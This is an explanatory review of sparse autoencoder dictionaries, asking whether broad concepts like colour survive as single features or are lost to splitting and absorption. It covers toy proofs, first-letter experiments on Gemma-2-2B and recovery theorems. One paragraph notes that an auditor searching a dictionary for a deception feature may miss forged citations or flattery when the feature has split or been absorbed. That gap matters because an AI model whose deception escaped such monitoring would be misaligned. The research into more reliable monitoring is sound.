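# Whether abstract concepts such as colour appear as single features in learned dictionaries

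## What a learned dictionary is, and what it would mean for colour to be one feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of entries, each a direction in that activity. On a given input, a few entries add up to roughly the larger network's activity. People then read the inputs on which an entry is active and try to name it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" as names from early dictionaries. Colour is a harder case because every mention of red is also a mention of a colour. A dictionary could hold one entry for colour, separate entries for red, blue and green, or all four, and any of these would describe the same text reasonably well.

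### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of d numbers, called activations, for every token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked partly with Pythia-70M, a small open model in which d is 512. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, used two models that each turn a whole text into a single vector, with d of 3,072 and 4,096.

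The obvious place to look for a concept is in one of the d numbers, a neuron, and this mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions in the d-dimensional space do better. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall the old example from word embeddings: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result corresponds to "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. In general form, the activation vector x is a weighted sum

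x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is the strength with which that concept is present in the text. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

The number of concepts m is probably far larger than d. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in a d-dimensional space, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, which is enough if few concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many concepts it can accommodate. The inner product of x with a probe vector bᵢ gives a reading of concept i. This reading equals zᵢ plus leakage from every other concept j that is present, in proportion to the inner product of bᵢ and aⱼ. If at most k concepts are present, each with strength no more than 1, and every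 such inner product is below ε/k, then the total leakage is below ε. With ten concepts present and inner products under 0.01, the reading is off by less than 0.1. Random directions meet this condition once d is of the order of k² log m, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with d.

The condition in that argument concerns one concept's probe vector and the other concepts' directions. It does not require the directions themselves to be perpendicular, and Garg and colleagues construct cases in which they are highly correlated but can still be read separately. So the directions for red and for colour could overlap a good deal and both still be readable.

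A linear probe for colour is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish texts that mention a colour from texts that do not. Training one requires labelled texts and a person who already knows which concept to look for, whereas an SAE can be trained without either.

### The autoencoder and its two settings

The standard SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, they are:

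encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation vector x, multiplies the result by a matrix E with n rows, adds a second offset c, and sets every negative number to zero (the ReLU function). This gives a list z of n numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D with n columns to get x̂, an approximation of x. A feature is one entry in this dictionary. It has a direction, which is a column of D, and an activation on each input, which is the corresponding number in z. Many papers call a feature a latent.

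The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂, which penalises bad reconstruction, plus the sum of the activations weighted by λ, which penalises the use of many features. The second term is an imperfect proxy for the real target, the number of active features (L0), and it also shrinks every activation towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore set this number directly. Their encoder, z = TopK(E(x − b)), keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, and their loss is the reconstruction error alone.

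That leaves the person training the dictionary with two main settings to choose. Width, the n above, limits how many different things can have an entry. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512-neuron layer, and Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million features on GPT-4. A dictionary can have fewer usable features than its width suggests, because some features die, meaning they stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. In their own largest dictionary, only 7% were dead.

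Sparsity, whether expressed as L0 or as a fixed k, limits how many dictionary entries can describe one input. If k is 32, only 32 entries can describe a token of "red", so an entry for colour competes with entries for red, the grammar of adjectives, and the topic of the sentence. Raising L0 or k improves reconstruction, but good reconstruction at high sparsity does not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation vector its own entry, but it would have no structure.

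Neither loss refers to colour or any other concept. A feature is named afterwards, when a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it and proposes a description. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude from this that an interpretation rests on a set of examples, not on a vector, and they define a concept as a set of inputs. Naming a feature from examples can also produce a name that is too broad, so a feature labelled "colour" may well be narrower than its label. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" got a high score from an automated method that relied mostly on recall.

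### Three things "a colour feature" could mean

The phrase covers at least three different objects. An *any-colour feature* is active whenever the text mentions a particular colour, whichever one it is. A *colour-topic feature* is active when the text is about colour as such, or uses the word. The *hue dimension* is the part of the activation space along which red differs from blue, so that its value matters and mere activity tells little. Four sentences separate them:

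| Sentence | Any-colour feature | Colour-topic feature | Hue dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car is red. | active | silent | at red |
| Her coat is blue. | active | silent | at blue |
| Pick a colour for the wall. | silent | active | no value |
| The train was late. | silent | silent | no value |

The sentence about the wall is hard to label. A tester could reasonably count the word "colour" as a case of the any-colour concept, and a feature active on the first three sentences would then be a perfect match. Under the stricter reading, the same feature would count as making an error. Because the result depends on the labels, the tester has to choose them before looking at the features.

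*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes an evaluation called RAVEL, which tests something close to the hue dimension. RAVEL treats facts as attributes with values. For example, Paris has the attribute *country* with the value France. In those terms, colour is an attribute and red is one of its values. A dictionary passes if changing some of its features switches the value (Paris is now in Japan) and leaves other attributes alone (people there still speak French). A dictionary with separate features for red, blue and green might do well on a colour version of this test without having a feature for colour in general. A single straight axis can separate red from blue, but a whole circle of hues may need a curved arrangement in two or more dimensions, called a concept manifold.

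### Broad and narrow concepts

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy by implication, in which a parent concept is present whenever its child is. Red is a child of colour in this sense, and Karvonen and colleagues use this pair as an illustration. In the set language of Zhang and colleagues, the inputs that mention red are a subset of the inputs that mention a colour. The implication holds only when "colour" means any colour, not colour as a topic. "The car is red" is not about the topic of colour, so a colour-topic feature should not activate on it, and a tester who treated that feature as the parent of red would wrongly report a failure.

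Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller dictionary, as when entries for red, blue and green replace an entry for colour. After a clean split, the larger dictionary has no colour entry. Feature absorption occurs when a broad feature does not activate on some of its cases because a narrower feature carries the broad direction there. For example, the colour feature may not activate on "red" because the red feature's direction contains part of colour's. The dictionary still has a colour entry, but its name is misleading because the feature does not activate on some colours.

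### Testing whether a concept is one feature

Suppose someone has found a feature whose strongest examples are all colour words. The most common check is to look at which tokens it is active on. Suppose 100 tokens in a sample of 1,000 name a colour (40 red, 30 blue and 30 green). The feature is active on all 60 blue and green tokens, on none of the red ones, and on four surnames, as in "Mr Green".

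- Precision, the share of its activations that are correct, is 60/64, or 0.94.
- Recall, the share of colour tokens that it catches, is 60/100, or 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.94 × 0.60 / (0.94 + 0.60), or 0.73.

Now suppose the sample contains 10 red tokens and 45 each of blue and green. The feature still does not fire on any red token, but its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.93. F1 can therefore be high even when the feature misses a child concept entirely, if that child is rare in the test data, so it is worth asking for recall on each child separately.

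Learned features can match a concept imperfectly. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that is active almost only on apostrophes but misses many of them. Two further features cover apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". In a dictionary for the model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that tracks words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on the token "short", although a linear probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it.

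Peng and colleagues use this check to define when a dictionary recovers a concept in activation. F1 must exceed a chosen level for some feature and some threshold on that feature's activation. Searching 131,072 features and many thresholds will turn up some matches by chance, so they pick the feature and threshold on one part of the labelled data and report F1 on another.

A variant of the same check shows whether the concept is spread over several features. It uses a k-sparse probe, which is a linear probe restricted to k chosen features (this k is unrelated to the k in TopK). If accuracy jumps when a second feature is added, the concept was probably split between the two. Chanin and colleagues saw such a jump for the letter L, where one feature covered the lowercase letter and another covered the uppercase one.

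Another check measures the cosine similarity between a feature's column of D and the direction of the concept. The value is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. This is straightforward in a toy model, where the experimenter has planted the directions. In a real model nobody knows the true direction of colour, so researchers use a substitute, such as the weights of a linear probe or a feature from another dictionary. A probe's weights are an imperfect substitute because they give the best direction for reading a concept, while a column of D gives the direction that writes it into the reconstruction. Garg and colleagues show that these directions can differ.

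A feature's direction can also match a concept when its activations do not, and the reverse can happen too. A composed feature's direction is the sum of two concepts' directions, such as those for colour and red. If these two directions are perpendicular and of equal length, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each. Peng and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.7 when they match features between dictionaries. By that standard, a feature that is active only on red could count as a colour feature.

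The reverse case follows from an identity that Peng and colleagues discuss. Write p for the strength of colour in a text and q for the strength of red. For any λ ≥ 0,

p·colour + q·red = (p + λq)·colour + q·(red − λ·colour)

Both sides give the same activation vector with the same number of features. As long as red never occurs without colour, both features are active on the same inputs as before. But the red feature now has a different direction, and the reconstruction error is the same for both versions. Their theorem for hierarchical concepts accordingly guarantees recovery in activation but not in direction. For parent and child concepts, at least, a poor match in direction seems weak evidence that a concept is missing.

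The remaining check is to *intervene* by changing a feature's activation, feeding the altered vector back into the model, and seeing how the output changes. Chanin and colleagues did this for "short". They set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the model's score for the right first letter fell relative to the other letters. A feature for the word "short" itself had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of this feature's direction that lay along the probe for "starts with S" and repeated the experiment, the effect disappeared. So the feature for "short" also encoded the first letter, which could not have been learned from its list of activating tokens.

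The effect that counts as success for colour depends on which meaning is being tested. Switching off an any-colour feature should make it harder for the model to tell that the text mentions a colour at all. Intervening on hue should turn the red car blue and leave it a car. Karvonen and colleagues measure two such properties, completeness (a small set of features captures the whole concept) and isolation (other concepts live in other features). They switch off between 5 and 500 features at a time and concentrate on sets of 20, so a good score at that size supports only the weaker claim that a small group of features, rather than a single one, holds the concept.

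### What hangs on the answer

Whether colour is one feature matters mainly because the same question arises for concepts that an auditor cares about. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature among the uses of a good dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a feature should catch every instance. Deception is a broad concept that covers forged citations, flattery and false claims of having run a test, among other things. If the dictionary has split it into narrower features, an auditor who searches for "deception" finds nothing and may conclude that the model does not represent it. If a narrower feature has absorbed part of the general one, the auditor finds a convincing deception feature that does not activate on, say, forged citations. For a concept that the auditor can already name, a probe is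 usually the better detector. Peng, Movva and colleagues review comparisons in which classifiers on SAE features did no better than classifiers on the raw activations. They recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody thought to specify, but there the auditor has only the list of features to go by and may not notice a concept that is missing from it.

Researchers have given four accounts of what happens to a broad concept. Chanin and colleagues hold that training for sparsity damages the broad feature whenever concepts form a hierarchy, and that no choice of width or sparsity seems enough to prevent it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predict that the damage is temporary, and that a broad feature lost as dictionaries grow will return alongside the narrower features beneath it once the dictionaries are large enough and sparsity is right. Others want to build the hierarchy into the dictionary,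 for example with Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and did best on absorption in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, question whether every concept is a single direction. If colour is not, searching for a single colour feature may mean looking for the wrong kind of structure.

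## The view that training for sparsity removes broad features

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting. One of their examples was base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A smaller dictionary had a single feature for it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, recounts that a larger dictionary trained on the same network had separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. He remarks that it would seem natural for the larger dictionary to keep a general base64 feature alongside the three narrow ones, and asks whether the general feature's absence is evidence that networks do not encode hierarchies.

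On this view, an abstract concept such as colour does not appear as a single feature because the training loss would remove it. The loss penalises feature activity, so when a broad feature is active alongside a narrow one, the dictionary can reduce the penalty by dropping the broad feature.

### Two features cost more than one

Let c be the direction for colour and r the direction for whatever red adds to it, where c and r are perpendicular unit vectors. A text that mentions red has the activation vector c + r. A dictionary with separate features for colour and red uses both at strength 1, so L0, the number of active features, is 2, and L1, the sum of their activations, is also 2. A dictionary with one composed feature along (c + r)/√2 uses that feature alone at strength √2, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so the loss is lower for the composed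 feature on either measure of sparsity.

This holds for any input that is a sum of several directions, whether or not they form a hierarchy. If the dictionary's columns have length 1 and activations cannot be negative, an exact reconstruction of x has an L1 of at least the length of x, and a single feature that points along x achieves this minimum. Suppose that each of a network's inputs is a picture of a circle, square or triangle in red, green or blue, and that each of the six properties has its own perpendicular direction. Six features, one for each property, can reconstruct all nine kinds of picture with an L0 and an L1 of 2. Nine features, one for each pair such as "green circle" or "red square", can do so with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41. The second dictionary has no feature for green or for colour in general. A dictionary with only six features could not give each kind of picture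 its own feature, so the sparser solution becomes available only when the dictionary grows.

Dorrell credits Till (2024) with the general argument that an SAE with enough features should encode combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves. There is some evidence of this in language models. Bussmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Chanin and colleagues, trained a second SAE on the decoder of a first one and split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

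### How a colour feature stops responding to red

A composed feature for red does not make a colour feature useless, since blue and green texts still need one. But the colour feature no longer has anything to contribute on red texts, and if it stays silent there the penalty falls. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a small family of dictionaries. Each dictionary in the family has two features and no offsets, and a number δ between 0 and 1 says how much of the colour direction the red feature has taken over. The colour feature's encoder row is c − δr and its decoder column is c. The red feature's encoder row is r and its decoder column is r + δc. There are three kinds of input:

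| Input | Colour feature | Red feature | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A colour other than red: c | 1 | 0 | c |
| Red: c + r | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)c + (r + δc) = c + r |
| No colour: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. The sum of the activations on a red input is 2 − δ, so if red occurs with probability p₁ and other colours with probability p₂, the expected penalty is

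p₁(2 − δ) + p₂

The penalty decreases as δ increases, at a rate of p₁. If 5% of inputs are red and another 20% have some other colour, the penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption (δ = 1), where the colour feature is active on every colour except red.

The total on a red input ends at 1 here, below the 1.41 of the earlier example, because the proof lets the red column grow to a length of √(1 + δ²). If every column must have length 1, the total becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so the conclusion holds. An L1 penalty therefore gives gradient descent a continuous slope towards absorption, whereas an L0 penalty does not, because both features stay active on red for every δ below 1 and the count drops only when absorption is complete.

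Chanin and colleagues state most of the proof's limits in its assumptions. The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not show that full absorption is the best solution overall, and their claim that training will favour full absorption assumes the SAE belongs to that family. The proof also assumes that the directions are perpendicular and that every concept present has a strength of exactly 1.

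The assumption about strength affects the result most. With colour at strength p and red at strength q, the absorbed dictionary relies on

p·c + q·r = (p − δq)·c + q·(r + δc)

This is the identity from the previous section with λ = −δ. The colour feature's activation increased there, so the feature could never switch off, but here it decreases. Because activations cannot be negative, the equation holds only when p is at least δq. If the two strengths vary independently, no single δ can switch off the colour feature on every red text and still reconstruct all of them.

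Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data. Their basic model has four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each representing a concept. One concept is present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. The SAE has four features, enough for one per concept. When the concepts occur independently, the SAE recovers all four perfectly. When one of the rarer concepts occurs only together with the common one, its feature becomes the sum of the two directions, and the common concept's feature no longer activates when the rarer one is present. The SAE still recovers the other two concepts, which remain independent, as cleanly as before. Since only the pattern of co-occurrence changed between the two runs, this is good evidence that hierarchy causes the problem.

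In the next experiment, the parent's strength varied a little, and absorption was partial. With both concepts at strength 1, the child's feature had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's had 0.22, instead of the 1.00 it would have had without the child. These figures match a δ of about 0.78. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its feature switched off completely, as the condition on p and q predicts. In another run, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, as "red" does in "red tape". The parent's feature then had an activation of 0.67 when both were present. Absorption was milder but still occurred, so it does not require an exact hierarchy.

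An SAE with a fixed number of active features has no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption can still help it, because each feature that stays silent allows another to be active. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so k is only an average per input. With twelve concepts and a k of 2, they again found clear absorption. In this model, an average of 2.14 concepts are present at once, slightly more than the number of features the SAE may use, but 1.9 features are enough if the child's feature also covers the parent. The result shows that absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty, but k was slightly too low in this test. A later section considers whether a correctly set k would avoid absorption.

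### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are beyond dispute. First letters form a hierarchy with words, since the token "short" implies "starts with S". They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few worked examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word's token. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words and tested on the remaining 20%. For each letter, they then picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

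For each letter, usually one feature, or at most a few, stood out clearly from the rest, so the dictionaries did contain something like "starts with S". But no SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. Absorption would cause low recall, but so would many other faults, so Chanin and colleagues had to find out where the missing information went.

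In one dictionary, for example, the main S feature does not activate on the token "short". A separate feature, which activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe. This is about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, so an auditor searching the dictionary for S features would probably overlook it. But its activation on "short" is about five times the main feature's usual activation, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main feature would have. The intervention described in the previous section confirmed that the model uses this component to name the letter.

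Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate to measure how common this is. For each letter, they first identify the main features, allowing more than one if the letter has split, as L had into uppercase and lowercase. They then look for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main feature is active. Such a token counts as a case of absorption if one other feature has a causal effect on the model's answer at least 1.0 greater than that of the next strongest feature, and a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

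The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. They examined several hundred SAEs and found it in every one. The rate is probably an underestimate, as they acknowledge, because it leaves out cases in which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature stays weakly active. They also measured it only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the word's own token has almost no effect.

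It is less certain that this applies to colour. "Starts with S" has thousands of child tokens, each a tiny part of the whole, whereas a few common words make up most mentions of colour. In the proof, the gain in sparsity from absorbing a child is proportional to how often the child occurs. If the same holds in real dictionaries, a colour feature would lose red and blue before mauve, and so would miss a large share of its cases. But spelling is an unusual concept because it is seldom needed directly in ordinary text, and a dictionary might treat a concept differently if it had more effect on the model's predictions.

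### The absorption score in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues turned this experiment into one of the standard tests in SAEBench. They give "red implies color" as a case where absorption should occur, but the test still uses first letters.

They changed the measurement in two ways. It no longer requires an intervention on the model, so it works at every layer, and it gives a degree of absorption for each token instead of a yes or no. It starts from the probe's direction and asks how much of that direction each active feature adds to the reconstruction, which is the feature's activation multiplied by the inner product of its decoder column with the probe. Let M be the total from the main features for the letter and A the total from the other features that contribute positively. If the main features supply less of the direction than the model's own activation contains, the score for that token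 is

A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is 0. If the main S feature adds 2 units and a feature for "short" adds 6, the score is 0.75. The overall score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues would have counted no absorption here, because the main feature is still active. But Karvonen and colleagues found that partial and shared absorption made up most cases in some SAEs.

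The added coverage has a limitation, since a score based on directions shows where the information is in the dictionary but not whether the model uses it. The default settings are also permissive, because any feature with a positive contribution counts towards A, however small its similarity to the probe. In a crowded space, many unrelated features will overlap slightly with the S direction by chance, so part of the score may reflect that overlap rather than absorption.

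Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. Absorption got worse as the dictionaries grew in all seven designs, though only slightly in the nested Matryoshka SAE. Absorption was also lower at higher L0. Chanin and colleagues had found the same two trends, which these results extend to several designs trained on the same 500 million tokens. But because the amount of data was fixed, the larger dictionaries had less of it per feature, so the test cannot separate the effect of width from that of insufficient training.

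An audit of six SAEBench evaluations by Chanin (2026), described in the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), did not include the absorption score. The audit compared scores with artificial data whose true features were known, measured how much the scores varied between repeated runs, and recommended against using two of the evaluations. The trends with width and sparsity are consistent across two studies, but without such a check, the size of a difference in absorption score between two particular SAEs deserves less trust.

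### Which features an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell's account is more general, since he asks which sets of features can coexist in a dictionary that minimises the loss. He studies the L1 loss with columns of length 1 and gives every input the best possible activations, instead of those an encoder would compute. He makes no assumption about how the data arose. To show that a dictionary is not optimal, he looks for a small change that would lower the loss.

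For two features the argument is short. Suppose that a dictionary has a colour feature and a red feature whose directions are at an angle θ. On every input, lower the colour feature's activation by ε times the red feature's activation, where ε is a small number, and add ε times the colour direction to the red feature's column. The reconstruction does not change. The red column is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, so bringing it back to length 1 raises red's activations by the same factor. Altogether the average L1 cost falls by

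ε(1 − cos θ) × (mean activation of red)

This is a saving unless the two directions are identical. The only obstacle is that the colour feature's activation must not go below zero. If red is sometimes active while colour is off, the colour feature needs a constant added to all its activations, which the offset b can cancel in the reconstruction but which still adds to the L1 cost. The constant must be ε times the highest activation that red reaches while colour is off. So the pair can resist the change only if

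(1 − cos θ) × (mean activation of red) ≤ (highest activation of red while colour is off)

When red never occurs without colour, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition fails for every angle except θ = 0. A strict parent and child therefore cannot both appear in an optimal dictionary. Chanin and colleagues needed perpendicular directions and fixed strengths to show that absorption lowers the training loss. This version of the argument needs neither assumption, but it covers only the first small step and leaves open how far absorption will go. Dorrell's full condition treats all the features together. The negated cosine similarities between one feature and each of the others, taken as a vector, must lie within the convex hull (the smallest convex region containing a set of points) of the other features' rescaled activations on inputs where the first feature is off.

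Features for red, blue and green satisfy the condition easily if each text mentions only one colour. When red is off, blue still reaches its full strength on some inputs. If that strength is 1 and blue occurs in 5% of inputs, the left-hand side is at most 0.1, even if the two directions are opposite, while the right-hand side is 1. For a whole set of mutually exclusive categories, where category j occurs with probability qⱼ and some inputs belong to none of them, Dorrell derives the exact requirement for each category k:

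Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1, summed over all j other than k

Perpendicular directions always meet the condition. Any arrangement of directions meets it if at least half of the inputs belong to no category, as with colour in ordinary text, where most words do not name a colour.

Splitting and absorption then seem to be two ways to reach the same stable arrangement. Splitting leaves only the features for single colours, while absorption also keeps the colour feature but narrows it to colours without a feature of their own. An auditor who names this feature from its strongest examples might see teal, mauve and beige and reasonably call it "colour".

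Dorrell applies similar reasoning to concepts that have no feature of their own. A small dictionary might have a colour feature but leave red in the reconstruction error. Because red is present only when colour is, tilting the colour feature's direction towards red lowers the loss, however different the two directions are. The broad feature survives, but its direction now partly reflects narrower concepts such as red. Its cosine similarity with a probe for colour would therefore be below 1, even if the feature were active on exactly the right texts.

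In this account, making the dictionary wider does not preserve broad features. If an input activates two features and the dictionary has room for more, a third feature that points straight at the input can reconstruct it with a smaller L1 penalty, as in the example of c + r. Repeating this for every input leads to a dictionary with one feature per datapoint. Dorrell, following Bach and colleagues (2008), shows that such a dictionary is a global optimum when width is unlimited. Inputs that lie on the same ray from the offset b can share a feature, and those very close to b need none. The feature for red would then also be replaced by features for particular red things in particular sentences. Peng and colleagues predict the opposite for large dictionaries with the right sparsity. Real dictionaries are far from Dorrell's limit, with tens of thousands of features for hundreds of millions of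 tokens, so the result indicates the direction in which an L1 penalty pushes but does not predict what a given SAE will contain.

### A test on GPT-2 small

If trained SAEs come close to the optimum, their features should satisfy the condition. Dorrell checked this on a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He ran it on about 65,000 tokens from the same web text collection as its training data and took the roughly 3,700 features active on more than 0.5% of them. He found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs of these features. When he included features active on as few as 0.2% of tokens, there were 77 million pairs and still no violations.

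Violations appeared on data unlike the SAE's training data. English Wikipedia produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature that responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", was active on so much of the French text that a grammatical feature for words like "as" and "like" was never active without it. In English, the grammatical feature is almost always active without the foreign-word feature. Dorrell also applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers of the model and found no violating pairs at layers 7 and 9, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. These results show that the condition can fail, so the absence of violations on the training distribution is informative.

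The result is probably weaker evidence than the count of 77 million pairs makes it seem. The condition depends on the child's highest activation while the parent is off, so a single unusual token can be enough for a pair to pass, as Dorrell notes. For example, a colour feature and a red feature would pass if the red feature activated once on "red tape" and the colour feature did not. Passing also doesn't prove that absorption is absent. In the artificial data where the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the two true features would have satisfied the condition for pairs, but the SAE still shifted about a third of the parent's activation to the child. The theory also leaves out the encoder, and the test covers only fairly common features. The word "red" is likely rarer than one token in 500, so the pair that matters for colour may not have been in the sample.

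The test supports only the narrower claim that this dictionary has no strictly nested pairs among its common features on the data it learned from. Such pairs would be absent if the loss removed them, but also if features were too noisy for any pair to be strictly nested.

The argument about base64 does not depend on how that is settled. Dorrell answers "likely 'no'" to the question of whether splitting shows that networks lack hierarchies, because dictionary learning splits hierarchies wherever they occur. If he is right, a wide dictionary would lose its general feature for base64, or for colour, whether or not the network has a direction for it, so the missing feature is hardly evidence either way.

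## The view that broad features return in dictionaries that are large enough

Peng and colleagues regard the loss of a broad feature as temporary as a dictionary grows. On this view, a dictionary with features for red, blue and green but none for colour is too small or too sparse, and a better one would have all four. Their theory starts from the claim that the model's activations are built from one definite list of features. A dictionary of any size then learns the most common features on that list.

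Some researchers dispute that SAEs can find such a list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used SAE stitching to show that learned dictionaries are incomplete. The theory also predicts this, since a dictionary with 4,000 features cannot hold a much longer list. The disagreement is over whether the features in a dictionary belong on the list.

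### One list of features

The theory has one postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. The weighted sum of directions is exact, with no negative weights and at most K of its M weights above zero. The directions must also satisfy a condition called lower restricted isometry. If A is the matrix of directions, then for some fixed γ between 0 and 1,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of weights v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two descriptions with K entries each differ in at most 2K places, so the condition ensures that two different descriptions never produce the same activation vector. Peng and colleagues call the M features atoms.

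The paper first proves that the dictionary is unique if the texts are varied enough. In that case, no other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer active features per text, and a dictionary with fewer entries needs at least 2K active features on some texts. But the proof requires texts for every combination of K atoms, including those with red but not colour, and no text has red without colour. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to parent and child concepts, and the case for a colour feature depends on a later theorem.

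### Which features a dictionary learns first

A real dictionary is smaller than M and reconstructs its inputs only approximately. Let pᵢ be the share of training texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m), the tail mass, be the sum of these shares over every atom outside the m commonest. The recovery principle says that a dictionary with m features and k = K recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

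provided that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Recovery here means that a feature matches the atom both in direction and in activation, to whatever level the experimenter chooses. The constant C depends on that level and on K, but not on m or M. A wider dictionary leaves a smaller tail, so more atoms pass the test, and an atom that has passed once continues to pass.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers only atoms whose rank is at most √(m/C). Since C is greater than 1, the guarantee for a dictionary with 131,072 features covers fewer than the 362 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that SAEs trained on artificial data recover a much larger share.

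To explain why a dictionary would learn atoms, the paper uses the example of a person with a small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The proof relies on a similar comparison. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs texts built from a certain set of K atoms, then some K of its features span nearly the same subspace as those atoms. The sets that contain "tree" have only "tree" in common, so the matching sets of features share exactly one feature, the one for "tree".

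The argument requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. It also assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every text and that their strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1.

### When one concept implies another

Red never occurs without colour, so the first of these assumptions fails. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for atoms that come in families of one parent and two children. Each text involves a fixed number of families, and every family involved contributes its parent and exactly one child. Each child must account for at least a share κ of its family's texts, and any two families must sometimes occur apart. The dictionary then recovers all three members of a family whenever the parent's prevalence satisfies

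pᵢ ≥ C · T(⌊m/3⌋)

where T now adds up the prevalence of all families outside the ⌊m/3⌋ commonest. This theorem guarantees a match in activation only.

The proof again compares sets. Texts that mention a colour share only the colour atom, because some mention red and others blue. Texts that mention red share two atoms, colour and red. So all the colour texts share exactly one learned feature, and all the red texts share exactly one more. The first is an any-colour feature, as defined in the opening section.

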